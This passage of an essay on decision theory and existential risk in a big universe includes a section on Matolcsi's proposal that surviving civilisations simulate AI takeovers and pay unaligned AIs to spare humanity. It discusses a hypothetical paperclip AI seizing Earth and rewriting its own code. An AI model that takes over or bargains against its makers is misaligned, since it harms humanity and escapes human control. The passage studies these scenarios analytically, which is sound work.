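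Dai thinks a far more capable successor civilisation should work out whether the idea makes sense, and he doesn't suggest that anyone attempt it now. He warns that a philosophical mistake could waste more value than our whole universe contains. His practical advice is to improve humanity's philosophical competence, especially by building AI that can correct its users' philosophical errors. He isn't sure whether the argument is a version of Pascal's mugging, in which someone wins every dispute by promising an absurdly large reward. On existential risk, the essay tends toward the opposite conclusion from its predecessor. If larger universes are within reach, survival here matters more, because an extinct civilisation can't investigate anything.

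### Paying an AI to spare its makers

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) proposes a more concrete bargain concerning AI takeover. He imagines a future in which humanity has settled much of the reachable universe and built a superintelligent AI that shares its goals. These survivors would simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI, convincingly enough to fool a young AI that has just taken over one of them.

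The survivors then watch what the AI does. To pass, it must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people alone. Before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, it must also change its own code so that it will let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. The survivors give it ten real planets if it passes, and at most a server to run on if it fails.

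Suppose an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips takes over the real Earth. It can't tell whether it is in a simulation. By sparing humanity, it would give up one planet if the world is real and gain ten if the world is simulated, so it should spare us unless it thinks the world is more than ten times as likely to be real as simulated. Once it has changed its code, it can fill the rest of the universe with paperclips.

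Matolcsi accepts that this amounts to a trade between branches where humanity keeps control of AI and branches where it doesn't. He says it involves no trick, despite his title. People in the luckier branches give up resources to help people in the others.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already criticized several plans of this kind. In one example, we ask an AI for half the universe and promise to give back 1% of the universe from our half. The AI would end up with 51% if it agreed and 100% if it refused. He also argued that a sensible AI would ignore threats to punish its simulated copies. Matolcsi replies that his plan avoids both problems because it asks for one planet, offers more in return, and takes what it offers from branches where humanity succeeded without the AI's help.

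Soares at first objected that the number of simulations makes no difference. Suppose humanity succeeds in a billionth of the branches, by weight, and runs a trillion simulations in each. An AI that simply counted copies would think it was a thousand times more likely to be simulated than real. But an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible across all branches would multiply its gains and losses in each branch by that branch's weight, and nothing the survivors own can make up for losing a whole universe in nearly every branch. Soares withdrew this as an objection to the plan once he saw that it asks for only one planet. If the survivors give ten planets for each of a trillion copies, the total is ten trillion planets, which is worth 10,000 planets after multiplying by a billionth, while the AI gives up only one. A single accurate prediction of the AI's choice and one transfer of ten trillion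 planets would work just as well, although Matolcsi would still run the simulations, in case the AI is less consistent than decision theorists expect.

### What the survivors can afford

Sparing people may require an AI to give up much more than a planet. The quickest way for it to start settling space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory. Leaving people alive could then delay it, and some galaxies recede out of reach every year. Matolcsi cites Ord's estimate that a year's delay loses one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Competing aliens could make the loss larger, but he argues that the nearest ones are probably at least 100 million light years away, so a year's delay would lose at most one part in 100 million.

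Let s be the share of branches that survive and c the fraction of its universe that each victorious AI gives up. For the AIs to break even, the survivors must give them a fraction c(1 − s)/s of what they own. The table shows this fraction for AIs that give up a single star, which Soares treats as roughly one part in 2⁷⁵ (about 4 × 10²²) of a universe, and for AIs that accept a year's delay.

| Share of branches that survive | Cost of one star per doomed branch | Cost of one year's delay per doomed branch |
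|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 3 × 10⁻²³ | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1% |
| 1 in 100 million | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Everything |
| 1 in 10 billion | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 100 times what they own |
| 1 in 2⁷⁵ | Everything | Far more than they own |

The disagreement is largely about s. Soares points out that a 20% chance of success does not mean that 20% of branches succeed, because the uncertainty may be about whether the problem is easy or hopeless for a civilisation like ours, and the answer would be much the same across branches. If an AI has killed us, the problem was probably hopeless, and hardly any branch that split from ours recently would have done better. If survival would have taken 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds, the survivors could give away everything they had and still not buy one star for each doomed branch.

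Matolcsi thinks the world is much more chaotic than that. Over a few years, a war over Taiwan might halt chip production, or a president might legalise research that leads to more capable scientists. Another participant tried to set a lower bound on this variation. One bit of quantum randomness 35 years ago could have determined whether someone like Soares was born. If his absence would raise the chance of takeover by even one in ten billion, that bit changes the outcome in at least one branch in ten billion. Over ten years, a few random bits could spare him an illness and give him an extra week of work, which on the same assumptions would change the chance of takeover by about one in ten trillion. Both figures are far larger than one in 2⁷⁵. Matolcsi added that if Soares really thought the outcome was so firmly fixed, he would do more good by buying bed nets against malaria.

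Soares answered that he doesn't know which way the outcome is fixed, and that he aims his work at the possible worlds where it can make a difference. This is a good answer, because the estimate of one in ten billion averages over easy, hard and hopeless versions of the problem, and in the hopeless version his work might achieve nothing. The participant who proposed the bound admitted that the averaging made the argument messy, and that one in ten billion would be a poor basis for trade anyway. As the table shows, a trade at those odds could secure stars but not a year's delay.

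Suppose we give equal credence to the hypothesis that 90% of branches succeed and the hypothesis that only one in 10²⁰ does. The expected share of survivors is 45%. But if an AI has taken over our branch, there is only a 9% chance that the first hypothesis is true. If it is, there are nine surviving branches for each doomed one, and rescue takes only a small share of their resources. Under the second hypothesis, the survivors don't have enough resources to compensate for a year's delay.

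Matolcsi has a possible way round this, because his AI must commit before it learns much about its situation. If it doesn't yet know which hypothesis is true, it can treat the offer as coming from 45% of branches and the sacrifice as falling on 55%, so a payment of 1.2c is enough. He compares this to insurance between young civilisations that don't yet know how capable they are, where those that turn out to be capable pay for the rest. But under the first hypothesis, the capable survivors would be paying to protect people in hopeless worlds that don't exist. Like Dai's total utilitarian, they would have to honour a bargain they would have wanted to make before learning the facts. The AI would also have to resist finding out more before it decided.

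### How far back to look for help

The people most likely to care about us are those who split from us recently and remember the same friends, but if Soares is right, nearly all of them died too. Branches that split from ours earlier include more survivors. Soares thinks that changing 75 quantum events 50 years ago would very likely be enough to save humanity, because it would change who was born. But those survivors are more like cousins than other versions of us, and they have far more doomed populations to choose from. Matolcsi replies that only the ratio of saved worlds to lost ones matters, and he is willing to look back as far as 200 years.

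The distance also affects whether our decisions have anything to do with the rescue. Matolcsi thinks that our resolving to pay when we succeed is evidence that similar people elsewhere resolve to pay for us. Soares compares this to a child who watches a firefighter carry a woman out of a burning building and says he would do the same if he were big enough. The child deserves almost no credit for the rescue. Matolcsi accepts the comparison for distant cousins, but not for survivors who are genetic copies of people alive now.

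Soares also doubted that survivors could find the right people to help. They would have to guess which civilisations had really existed and died, out of far more that could have existed but never did. He thought that even a superintelligent AI might be left with 1,000 bits of uncertainty, or 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, so any help meant for us would be spread too thinly to matter. He dropped this argument when he and Matolcsi tried to agree on terms for a bet Matolcsi had offered. Survivors could wait until they found real aliens in their own part of space who were about to build a dangerous AI, and use them as their sample. As long as an AI can't tell which case it is in, it has a reason to accept the offer.

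Survivors also don't know what the AI that killed their counterparts wanted, which could be anything from paperclips to giant gold obelisks. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible goals, no single branch can devote resources to all of them. But each branch can use a quantum device to pick one goal at random, with probability proportional to how often AIs with that goal arise. Every kind of AI then receives its proper share of the resources survivors give across all the branches.

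### Who pays

Soares expects survivors to have better uses for their resources. He guesses that one large flourishing universe is worth more than twice as much as two half-sized ones, so a trade that moves resources between branches loses value even if arranging it takes no resources. Matolcsi agrees that a total utilitarian should refuse to give up ten planets for one, but he would still give them up because he also has the ordinary wish that his friends and their children not be killed. He adds that people who would not give up a hundred-millionth of a universe to save our children should stop appealing to the children's deaths when they warn about AI.

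If the universe were divided equally among the eight billion people alive today, 80 of them together would own one part in 100 million, enough for a year's delay when half of the branches survive. But they would have to hand over their shares after the danger was over. One reader compared Matolcsi's pledge to a child's promise to spend all his money as an adult on comic books, a promise the adult would ignore. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well keep a solemn promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money that way. After other readers warned that firm commitments could expose people to blackmail, he replaced the pledge with a looser one. Under the new pledge, if he lives to see humanity succeed, he will remember how frightening the present was and support the plan unless someone finds a serious objection.

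Others may bargain with the same AI for something different. A victorious AI could run its own simulations and reward copies of itself for ignoring humans. An AI elsewhere that wants staples could offer a paperclip maker two planets of paperclips for one planet of staples. Matolcsi thinks humans would usually outbid them, because humans value the Earth far more than its share of the universe's matter would suggest, while a staple maker has no special interest in it. Soares still expects that if anyone bargains for us, it will mostly be aliens acting on their own preferences, and that the result is more likely to be strange than pleasant for us.

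### Insurance and prevention

Even if the bargain works, it saves very little of the value at stake in Bostrom's argument. Humanity would keep one planet, and the AI would take everything else within reach. Suppose a project lowers the risk of AI takeover from 20% to 19%. On an additive view, the project adds 0.01V without the bargain and almost exactly as much with it, because one planet is such a small part of V. As one of Matolcsi's readers noted, trade between branches multiplies the value of success but does not change which outcomes are better. Each additional branch that succeeds leaves one fewer to rescue and can itself offer AIs in other branches something in trade. Matolcsi also wants people to keep working to prevent AI takeover in the normal way.

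The bargain could make more difference to someone who cares only about people alive today. If AIs that take over spare everyone half of the time, the same project saves 40 million people in expectation instead of 80 million. If they spare everyone 9% of the time, it saves about 73 million. The project would probably save more people than either figure, since an AI might kill many people while taking over, before it had any reason to be generous. Matolcsi concedes that his plan would not prevent this. A few planets are a small loss compared with the risk that another AI takes over first.

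The pandemic researcher has even less to hope for, because a pathogen that kills everyone leaves no victor to accept the survivors' offer. One reader suggested that survivors could instead simulate many possible worlds, find people who are about to die from any cause, and let them continue living in the survivors' universe. That would cover pandemics as well as AI, but it helps the people who die here only if a simulated copy elsewhere counts as their survival. It also requires that some branch survive to run the simulations.

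Relying on rescue has another drawback if the reasoning behind the bargain is correct, because we can expect others to help us only because their decisions resemble ours. If we put less effort into prevention because we expect help, we should expect our would-be rescuers to have done the same. Suppose this raises the risk of takeover from 20% to 30% in every branch like ours. Each surviving branch would then give up 0.43c instead of 0.25c, which is still tiny, but another 10% of these branches would lose everything except the Earth.

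## Whether to be more or less cautious

The pandemic researcher must sometimes choose between a project that is sure to do some good and one that will probably fail but would do much more good if it worked. Many people prefer the sure thing even when the gamble does more good on average. Whether a big world should change their minds depends on what they are unwilling to gamble with.

Someone who is averse to risk in the total value of the universe worries that things as a whole will turn out badly. Someone who is averse to risk in the difference she makes worries that her own work will achieve nothing, even if the universe does well without her. These two people make the same choices if nothing of value exists except what they produce, but different choices in a big world.

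### Gambling with the total

Suppose one project adds 1 unit of value for certain, and another has an even chance of adding 3 units or nothing, for an average of 1.5. Economists usually represent risk aversion by a utility that rises ever more slowly as value grows, such as ln(1 + x), where x is the total value and ln is the natural logarithm. If nothing else exists, the sure project gives a utility of ln 2, or 0.693. The gamble gives half of ln 4, which is also 0.693, so the two are equally good.

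Adding a background worth 100 units makes the same person prefer the gamble. The sure project now gives ln 102, or 4.625, and the gamble gives the average of ln 104 and ln 101, or 4.630. She would prefer the sure project only if it added more than 1.489 units, which is nearly the gamble's average gain.

Her attitude to risk is the same as before. But with so much value already there, the projects cover only a short stretch of the curve, which is practically a straight line, and someone whose utility is a straight line simply maximises expected value. (The average view became additive in much the same way when Tarsney and Thomas added a large background population.)

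Survival elsewhere can make a cautious person less keen on preventing existential catastrophe. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) remark in *On the desire to make a difference* that risk aversion about total value might strengthen the case for preventing catastrophes, although it can also weaken it. Suppose one project lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 19%, while another makes every surviving future 1% better, and a future without a catastrophe is worth 100 units. In expected value, the first project does 1.25 times as much good as the second. With the utility function ln(1 + x) and no value elsewhere, it does 5.9 times as much, because it reduces the chance of the worst outcome. With 10,000 units of value elsewhere, the ratio falls to 1.26.

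Under some kinds of risk aversion, the amount of value already known to exist doesn't affect a person's willingness to take a given bet. This is true if utility has the form 1 − a^(−x), with a greater than 1.

A known background also makes no difference to choices under Buchak's theory of risk, risk-weighted expected utility, if utility is linear. On her theory, a cautious person starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by something smaller than its probability p, such as p². The gamble's 0.5 chance of 3 units is then worth 3 × 0.5², or 0.75 units, which is less than the sure project's 1 unit. A background of exactly 100 raises these values to 100.75 and 101, so the sure project is still better.

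### When the background is uncertain

We don't know how much value there is elsewhere, and this uncertainty matters to Buchak's cautious person too. Suppose the background value follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 10, so it has about a two-thirds chance of being between 90 and 110. Taking the gamble raises the standard deviation of the total only from 10 to 10.1, which hardly matters to her. The table gives the sure gain that each person would consider as good as the gamble.

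| Background | Utility ln(1 + x) | Buchak's theory with p² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Exactly 100 | 1.49 | 0.75 |
| 100 on average, standard deviation 10 | 1.49 | 1.44 |

One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Nearly everyone agrees that we should choose a dominant option, whatever our attitude to risk. Ordinarily this principle settles few choices, since a gamble that may yield nothing doesn't dominate a sure gain. But *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) shows that, under certain conditions, enough background uncertainty makes the option with the higher expected value dominant, so caution is no reason to refuse it.

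For example, suppose the background is equally likely to lie above or below some central value, and the probability that it lies more than d units away is e^(−d/s), so a larger s means more uncertainty. If s is 10, the sure project cuts the probability of any very low total to 90% of what it would be with neither project, and the gamble cuts it to 87%, so the gamble is safer even for someone who cares only about avoiding such totals. If s is 1, the figures are 37% and 52%, and the sure project is safer. The gamble becomes dominant when s reaches about 2.1.

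For the gamble to dominate, the background must be uncertain enough compared with the stakes, and its extreme values can't be too improbable. A bell curve fails the second condition because its probabilities fall faster and faster away from the average. If the standard deviation is 10, the sure project is still less likely than the gamble to lead to totals more than about 4.7 standard deviations below the centre. The gamble then doesn't strictly dominate, although this matters only to someone who gives great weight to possibilities of about one in a million.

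The calculation also makes the strong assumption that the background is independent of the gamble. We are unsure which kinds of minds are conscious and how much their experiences matter, and the answers would raise or lower the value of lives here and elsewhere together. Even with many civilisations, there may therefore be much less independent uncertainty than we would expect from their number.

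### How far caution survives

The uncertainty can also come from the other gambles in a person's own life. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that people who follow Buchak's theory and think about their lives as a series of choices end up doing roughly what expected utility theory recommends. Bad luck on every gamble is unlikely, so a policy of taking good gambles is much less risky than taking any one of them alone.

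In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson proves a version of this claim. Take two options with different expected values and follow each with the same series of independent gambles. If the gambles stay risky but their variance has an upper limit, both ordinary expected utility theory and Buchak's theory will usually favour the option with the higher expected value once the series is long enough.

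The series may have to be very long. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1% chance of curing 101. If her utility is the square root of the number cured, she needs to face the choice about 2,540 times before always gambling is the better policy. With a logarithm she needs about 5,060. (For Buchak's theory with p², Wilkinson gives a figure of 11, but the formula itself gives roughly 320,000.)

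Wilkinson concludes that risk aversion still matters. It decides between options with equal expected value, and someone whose utility function has the form 1 − a^(−x) never comes to favor the gamble, however many gambles follow. For any given number of later gambles, someone sufficiently risk-averse will still refuse the present one, and so will someone moderately risk-averse if its stakes are high enough. He thinks this last exception matters most, because a theory of choice most needs to be right when a great deal is at stake, such as when a leader is deciding whether to start a war.

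Extinction belongs in the same category. No other decision the researcher makes will have stakes that are large compared with the future of humanity, so her later choices can't make her neutral about gambling with it. Other civilisations might make her neutral, if their futures are about as large as ours and she is unsure how they will turn out.

### One gamble in many places

A big world can also remove risk by repeating the gamble. If quantum chance decides the outcome separately in each branch, half of the future branches, by weight, gain 3 units and half gain nothing. The weighted average gain is exactly 1.5 units, compared with 1 from the sure project, so someone whose caution applies to the whole set of branches faces no risk.

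Many worlds makes people bolder only if they apply their utility curves to all the branches together. The agent in Wallace's theorem applies hers within each branch, and with the curve ln(1 + x) the gamble is then worth 0.693, the same as in a single world.

If the researcher follows evidential decision theory, she should also count the gambles of her duplicates in distant regions, of whom there may be thousands or millions. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, argues that anyone who follows this theory must in practice maximise expected value when making moral decisions.

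With a finite number of duplicates, a very cautious person may still prefer the safer option. With infinitely many, Wilkinson compares the total value inside larger and larger spheres. If each duplicate's gamble succeeds or fails independently, the option with the higher expected value produces more total value in every sphere beyond a certain size, with probability one, so choosing it is no longer a gamble. The result still holds if many of the other agents are only slightly like the person choosing, and if a minority tend to do the opposite of what she does. Wilkinson thinks a probability of 0.01 or 0.001 that the universe is infinite is enough, except for people who would give up such a chance of an infinite gain to avoid a finite loss.

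Wilkinson also considers gambles whose outcomes are connected. If the researcher's strategy works, that may be evidence that it works for her duplicates as well. The argument still holds if this connection shrinks toward zero with distance, which he finds highly plausible.

For many gambles with existential risk, it is not plausible that the outcome would differ between branches or regions, because we are uncertain about a fact that is the same in all of them. Suppose a vaccine design relies on a mechanism that the human immune system either has or lacks. If the design fails here because the mechanism is missing, it fails for every duplicate of us, however far away. The next table shows what happens when either one civilisation or a hundred choose between the sure project and the gamble, if the researcher's utility is ln(1 + x), where x is the civilisations' combined gain.

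| | One civilisation | A hundred civilisations |
|---|---|---|
| Sure project | 0.69 | 4.62 |
| Gamble with a separate outcome in each | 0.69 | 5.01 |
| Gamble that succeeds in all or fails in all | 0.69 | 2.85 |

The duplicates make the researcher bolder if their outcomes are separate, but much more cautious if a shared fact decides all of them, since a hundred civilisations then win or lose together. In that case, she would prefer a sure gain of only 0.17 units per civilisation to the gamble. A background of 10,000 units that the gamble can't affect would reverse this, and she would accept no less than 1.49 units. Her caution depends on how much is at stake in her decision compared with how much isn't.

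### Caring about one's own difference

Greaves and colleagues describe Evie, a donor with $1,000 to give. She believes preventing extinction does the most good on average, but her gift has perhaps one chance in a trillion trillion of deciding whether humanity survives. She could instead support a health charity that will very probably help someone. Many people in her position choose the health charity and explain the choice as risk aversion.

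As Greaves and colleagues point out, this explanation works only if Evie is averse to risk in the difference she makes. The danger of extinction exists whether she gives or not, and her gift can only reduce it. The risk she avoids is that her money will be wasted.

The difference someone makes is the outcome if she acts minus the outcome if she does nothing. Any background cancels out, as it does on an additive view, even if nobody knows its size. The sure project still makes a difference of 1, and the gamble a difference of 3 or 0. Someone who values each outcome by the logarithm of one plus the difference she makes is still indifferent between the two projects, so a big world doesn't change how cautious she is.

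Greaves and colleagues argue that this attitude conflicts with benevolence, by which they mean preferring whatever is better for the world. In one of their examples, someone must choose before a fair coin lands. The numbers give the value of the world.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 20 + x |

Under A, a fair coin decides whether the world is worth 10 or 20. Under B, it decides whether the world is worth 10 or 20 + x. If x is positive, B stochastically dominates A. But A makes a difference of 10 whether the coin lands heads or tails, whereas B makes no difference on heads and a difference of 20 + x on tails. A person whose utility is the square root of the difference she makes chooses A unless x is at least 20. When x is between 0 and 20, she therefore turns down the better prospect for the world to avoid the risk of making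 no difference.

The problem gets worse when many people think this way. In one example, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe option that saves two lives but does a small harm and a risky option that saves either four lives or none. The risky options are linked so that if both men choose them, exactly one succeeds and four lives are saved. Two safe choices also save four lives but do the harm twice. Each man still prefers the safe option if the harm is small enough.

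An infinite universe contains infinitely many people in Rio's position. If every duplicate of the researcher chooses the sure project, each of their civilisations gains 1 unit. If they all gamble and the outcomes are independent, the average gain is 1.5 units. Greaves and colleagues note that a group avoids this kind of loss if its members care about the difference they make together, but they ask why any particular group should be the one that counts. Duplicates who decide alike are an obvious candidate. A researcher who cares about the difference these duplicates make together will gamble if their outcomes are independent, but will be cautious if their outcomes all depend on the same fact.

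Evie might also object that nobody really knows the probabilities in extinction work, whereas trials have measured the effects of health charities. Greaves and colleagues reply with an example involving two urns. The first holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and the second holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. Bussaba and Rochana each choose an urn, and someone draws one ball from each urn. Bussaba wins if the ball from her urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A win saves ten lives with the first urn and slightly more with the second. If both women choose the second urn, exactly one of them wins, so together they are certain to save more lives than if both choose the first. But if each dislikes unknown odds about the difference she herself makes, both choose the first.

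None of this makes it wrong to want one's work to matter. Greaves and colleagues suggest that this wish may really be for a more meaningful life, and they leave open whether it can justify choices like Evie's. But they argue that she can't defend her choice as the cautious way to do good.

### Whether caution could favour extinction

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that longtermists who are moderately cautious about the total should prefer a charity that increases the risk of extinction to one that reduces it. Pettigrew presents this disturbing implication as a challenge to longtermism, not as a case for ending humanity.

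His model has four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of extremely happy human life.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

The fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other futures become more likely in proportion. This raises the expected value by about a billion units, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one.

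Pettigrew then applies Buchak's theory with the risk function p^1.5. Someone with this attitude to risk values an even chance of 100 units or nothing at about 35 units, so she is cautious but not absurdly so. Yet the theory gives the miserable future almost five times as much weight as the happy one. By her standards, the fund makes things worse by about nine million units, and raising the risk of extinction would make things better.

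Pettigrew also argues that even people who like risk should choose cautiously on behalf of others. In his example, eight climbers are roped together, and if the leader falls on the next stretch, everyone will be badly hurt. Five would want to go on and three would want to turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because the preferences of those who fear the risk deserve extra weight when harm is possible. The comparison is imperfect, since all eight climbers exist whatever she decides, whereas nearly all the people in the long futures would exist only if humanity survived. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* adds that our actions affect which attitudes to risk future people will have, and makes the practical objection that a cautious person could try to make the miserable future less likely instead of giving up on the future.

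A known, fixed amount of value elsewhere does not affect Pettigrew's argument. His utility function is linear in value, so it adds the same utility to every option.

An uncertain background can overturn this conclusion. Suppose the value of everything beyond our control follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10¹⁹ units, which is the value of one long happy future. By the same cautious standard, the fund now makes things better by about 800 million units, close to the billion that expected value gives. Without a background, a long happy future here was the best possible outcome for the universe, and Buchak's theory gives the best outcomes very little weight. With the background, the universe may be worse than average even if humanity flourishes, or better than average even if humanity suffers, so the happy future gets about 82% of the weight that expected value would give it, instead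 of 0.3%.

Branches can have a similar effect. If the probabilities in the table are weights of branches, the fund moves some weight to the happy future and a hundredth as much to the miserable one. The value of the whole set of branches is then certain to rise, so someone who is cautious about that value would favour the fund.

However, Pettigrew's argument survives if the fates of civilisations depend on the same facts. Suppose there is a 1 in 50,000 chance that half of all civilisations like ours have long happy futures, and that otherwise none do. Our own chance is still 1 in 100,000. But we then have a long happy future only if the universe is full of them, which puts it at the top of the range of possible totals. The cautious person again gives that outcome less than half a per cent of its ordinary weight, so the fund is the worse choice. Appealing to a large universe therefore answers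 Pettigrew only if other civilisations succeed or fail largely independently of ours.

### A safe project or a long shot

The researcher's programme lowers the risk of extinction from 2.0% to 1.9%. Suppose she could instead spend the money on a search for a drug against a whole family of viruses. The search has a 10% chance of lowering the risk to 0.5% and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. On average it lowers the risk by 0.15 percentage points.

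If ours is the only history, the search is safer than her programme. It gives humanity a 98.15% chance of survival, compared with 98.1%. Since the only two outcomes are that humanity survives or doesn't, the search stochastically dominates the programme and is the better choice however cautious she is about the total. It also gives her a better chance of being the person who made the difference, 0.15% compared with 0.1%.

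There is a real choice between safety and risk only when the percentages describe branches. In that case, her programme is certain to save 0.1% of the coming branches, by weight. If the search succeeds in some branches and fails in others, it is certain to save 0.15% of them, which is clearly better. But if the drug works in every branch or in none, the search has a 10% chance of saving 1.5% of the branches and a 90% chance of saving none.

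| What she cares about | Success differs between branches | Success depends on a shared fact |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of survivors | Search | Search |
| Share of survivors, using Buchak's theory with p² | Search | Programme |
| The same, plus an uncertain background | Search | Search |
| Square root of the difference she makes to the share | Search | Programme |

Using the logarithm of the share would not make her choose the programme, because the logarithm is nearly a straight line between 98% and 99.5%. The background in the third row need not be very uncertain. A bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1% of the value of our own future is enough, provided that the background is independent of whether the drug works.

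Background uncertainty helps less with Evie's choice between a health charity and a minute chance of preventing extinction. *Layman’s Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* notes that people use the same preference for a guaranteed payoff to justify avoiding speculative research, and that Tarsney's result counts against this justification. But *Exceeding expectations* warns that background uncertainty produces stochastic dominance much less readily when minuscule probabilities determine which option has the higher expected value.

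The earlier calculation with s shows roughly how much less. With the sure gain still at 1 unit and the gamble's average at 1.5, an even chance of 3 units becomes dominant when s is about 2.1. A 1% chance of 150 units requires an s of about 170, and a one-in-a-million chance of 1.5 million units requires an s of about 1.7 million. For these long shots, the background uncertainty has to be larger than the prize. If Evie's prize is a future with 10⁵² lives, uncertainty about how many animals have lived on Earth could not be large enough. She would need to be seriously unsure about distant civilisations with populations on that scale.

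It may seem strange that a gift to charity should depend on aliens. In *In defense of fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2022) uses this kind of strangeness to argue for accepting tiny chances of enormous value. He contends that anyone who refuses such chances faces several problems, including that her choices must depend on remote events she can't affect, such as events in ancient Egypt. Maximising expected value avoids this dependence, but it requires a donor to prefer one chance in a trillion trillion of saving humanity to almost certainly helping someone who is ill today.

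## When other civilisations could use our region of space

A civilisation in a galaxy within travelling distance could come here, unlike one in a distant region or another branch. If humanity died out before settling the galaxies around us, such a civilisation might settle them. Some of what Bostrom counted as astronomical waste would then be used.

Other civilisations' potential use of our region matters even on an additive view. The background population dropped out of earlier comparisons because its value, B, was the same whether or not we survived. Suppose now that, if we went extinct, neighbours would take over a share r of the resources our descendants would have used, and would do a fraction u as much good with them. The total is then B + V if we survive, where V is the value our descendants would create, and B + ruV if we don't. Extinction therefore loses V(1 − ru) instead of V.

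Maxime Riché estimated r in a series of posts in 2025. He writes that if we follow evidential decision theory, other civilisations would recover at least 84% of the resources we failed to use, which makes work against extinction correspondingly less important.

### How civilisations might fill space

The estimate builds on a model from *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). Loud aliens expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the space they occupy, while quiet aliens do not do all three. The model's three unknowns are how many difficult steps lead to a loud civilisation, how often one arises, and how fast it spreads.

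A hard step in evolution is one that would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are n hard steps, the chance of completing them all rises with the nth power of the time available. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to succeed. On the rare planets that do succeed, each hard step takes, on average, the habitable period divided by n + 1, and the same average time is left over at the end. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years. Life appeared after roughly 0.4 billion years, which suggests about 12 steps. About 1.1 billion years remain, which suggests about four. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle value.

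On this model, we seem to have arrived very early. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand, and the extra time makes their planets far more likely to produce advanced life. More than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by arguing that if loud civilisations will soon fill space, and nobody like us can arise in space they already hold, then any civilisation that sees an empty sky must be early.

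They estimate how often loud civilisations arise by assuming that our date is a typical starting date for one. They also conclude that these civilisations spread at more than half the speed of light, because we see none in the sky. A slowly expanding civilisation would appear as a patch much larger than the full moon, but one that spreads at nearly the speed of light arrives soon after its light does, so few observers ever see it coming.

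On these estimates, loud civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe. Our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, and each would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

### Where the 84% comes from

The value of r depends heavily on how we average over crowded and empty universes. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Under the first, we are alone, our descendants would get all the space within reach, and that space would stay empty without them. Under the second, civilisations like ours are a hundred times as common, our descendants would get a tenth as much space, and neighbours would take 90% of that share if we died out.

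Under causal decision theory, the space at stake is 1 unit on the first hypothesis and 0.1 on the second. Neighbours would recover 0.09 of those 1.1 units, so r is 8%. Under evidential decision theory, we also count duplicates who choose as we do, and there are a hundred times as many of them on the second hypothesis. The second hypothesis therefore contributes 10 units, of which neighbours would recover 9. The total at stake is 11 units, so r is 9/11, or 82%.

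Riché's calculation has the same form but uses a range of densities. More crowded universes contain more duplicates of us, up to the density at which loud civilisations would have filled the sky or taken the Earth before we could evolve. Most of the weight therefore falls on universes that are about as crowded as they can be while still leaving our sky empty. In the model he prefers, these have around 40 expanding civilisations in a volume the size of the one we could affect. He measured areas on a graph and found that 16% of our share would go unused without us.

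A more cautious model assumes that probes travel at 80% of the speed of light. After giving extra weight to universes with more duplicates of us and allowing for the fact that we see no other civilisations, it estimates that our descendants would arrive to find 95% of the reachable universe already taken. If we went extinct, neighbours would eventually settle 64% of the remaining 5%, leaving less than 2% of the reachable universe empty.

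These figures fall sharply without the duplicates. Under causal decision theory, Riché puts r at no more than 50% on the model he prefers and no more than 1% on the cautious one. The average view also supports a low figure, since one civilisation makes less difference to the average in a crowded universe.

Delay would also lower r, because some stars would burn out before anyone used them. Riché guesses that this might remove 6% of the recovered resources, which would reduce the 84% to 79%. Neighbours who start late also can't get as far. A civilisation that sets out ten billion years from now at 80% of the speed of light could reach only 15% of the volume open to us, because the expansion of the universe will have carried the rest out of reach.

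### Whether anyone is in reach

These neighbouring civilisations may not exist. According to *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, we know so little about how easily life and intelligence arise that there is a large probability of little or no alien life, even if we start from the optimistic estimates in the literature. In that case, r is close to zero unless Earth produces a successor.

The argument from our early arrival is inconclusive because it relies on two different comparison groups. Its estimate of the number of hard steps assumes that the Earth is typical of planets that stay habitable for about five billion years. But its conclusion that we are early depends on comparing us with civilisations on all planets, including those around stars that last for trillions of years. If we compared ourselves only with civilisations on planets like the Earth, the date of our arrival would be much less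 surprising, because star formation is declining and nearly all the life on such planets will appear within the next 50 billion years.

The empty sky is also weaker evidence of absence than it looks. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that machines could spread through space without leaving signs we would notice. Hanson and colleagues similarly allow that loud civilisations might only slightly change how their space looks, in which case we could no longer infer that they expand fast, and astronomers might find faint circular borders in the sky. The usual searches could miss neighbours in either case, though neither possibility shows that there are any.

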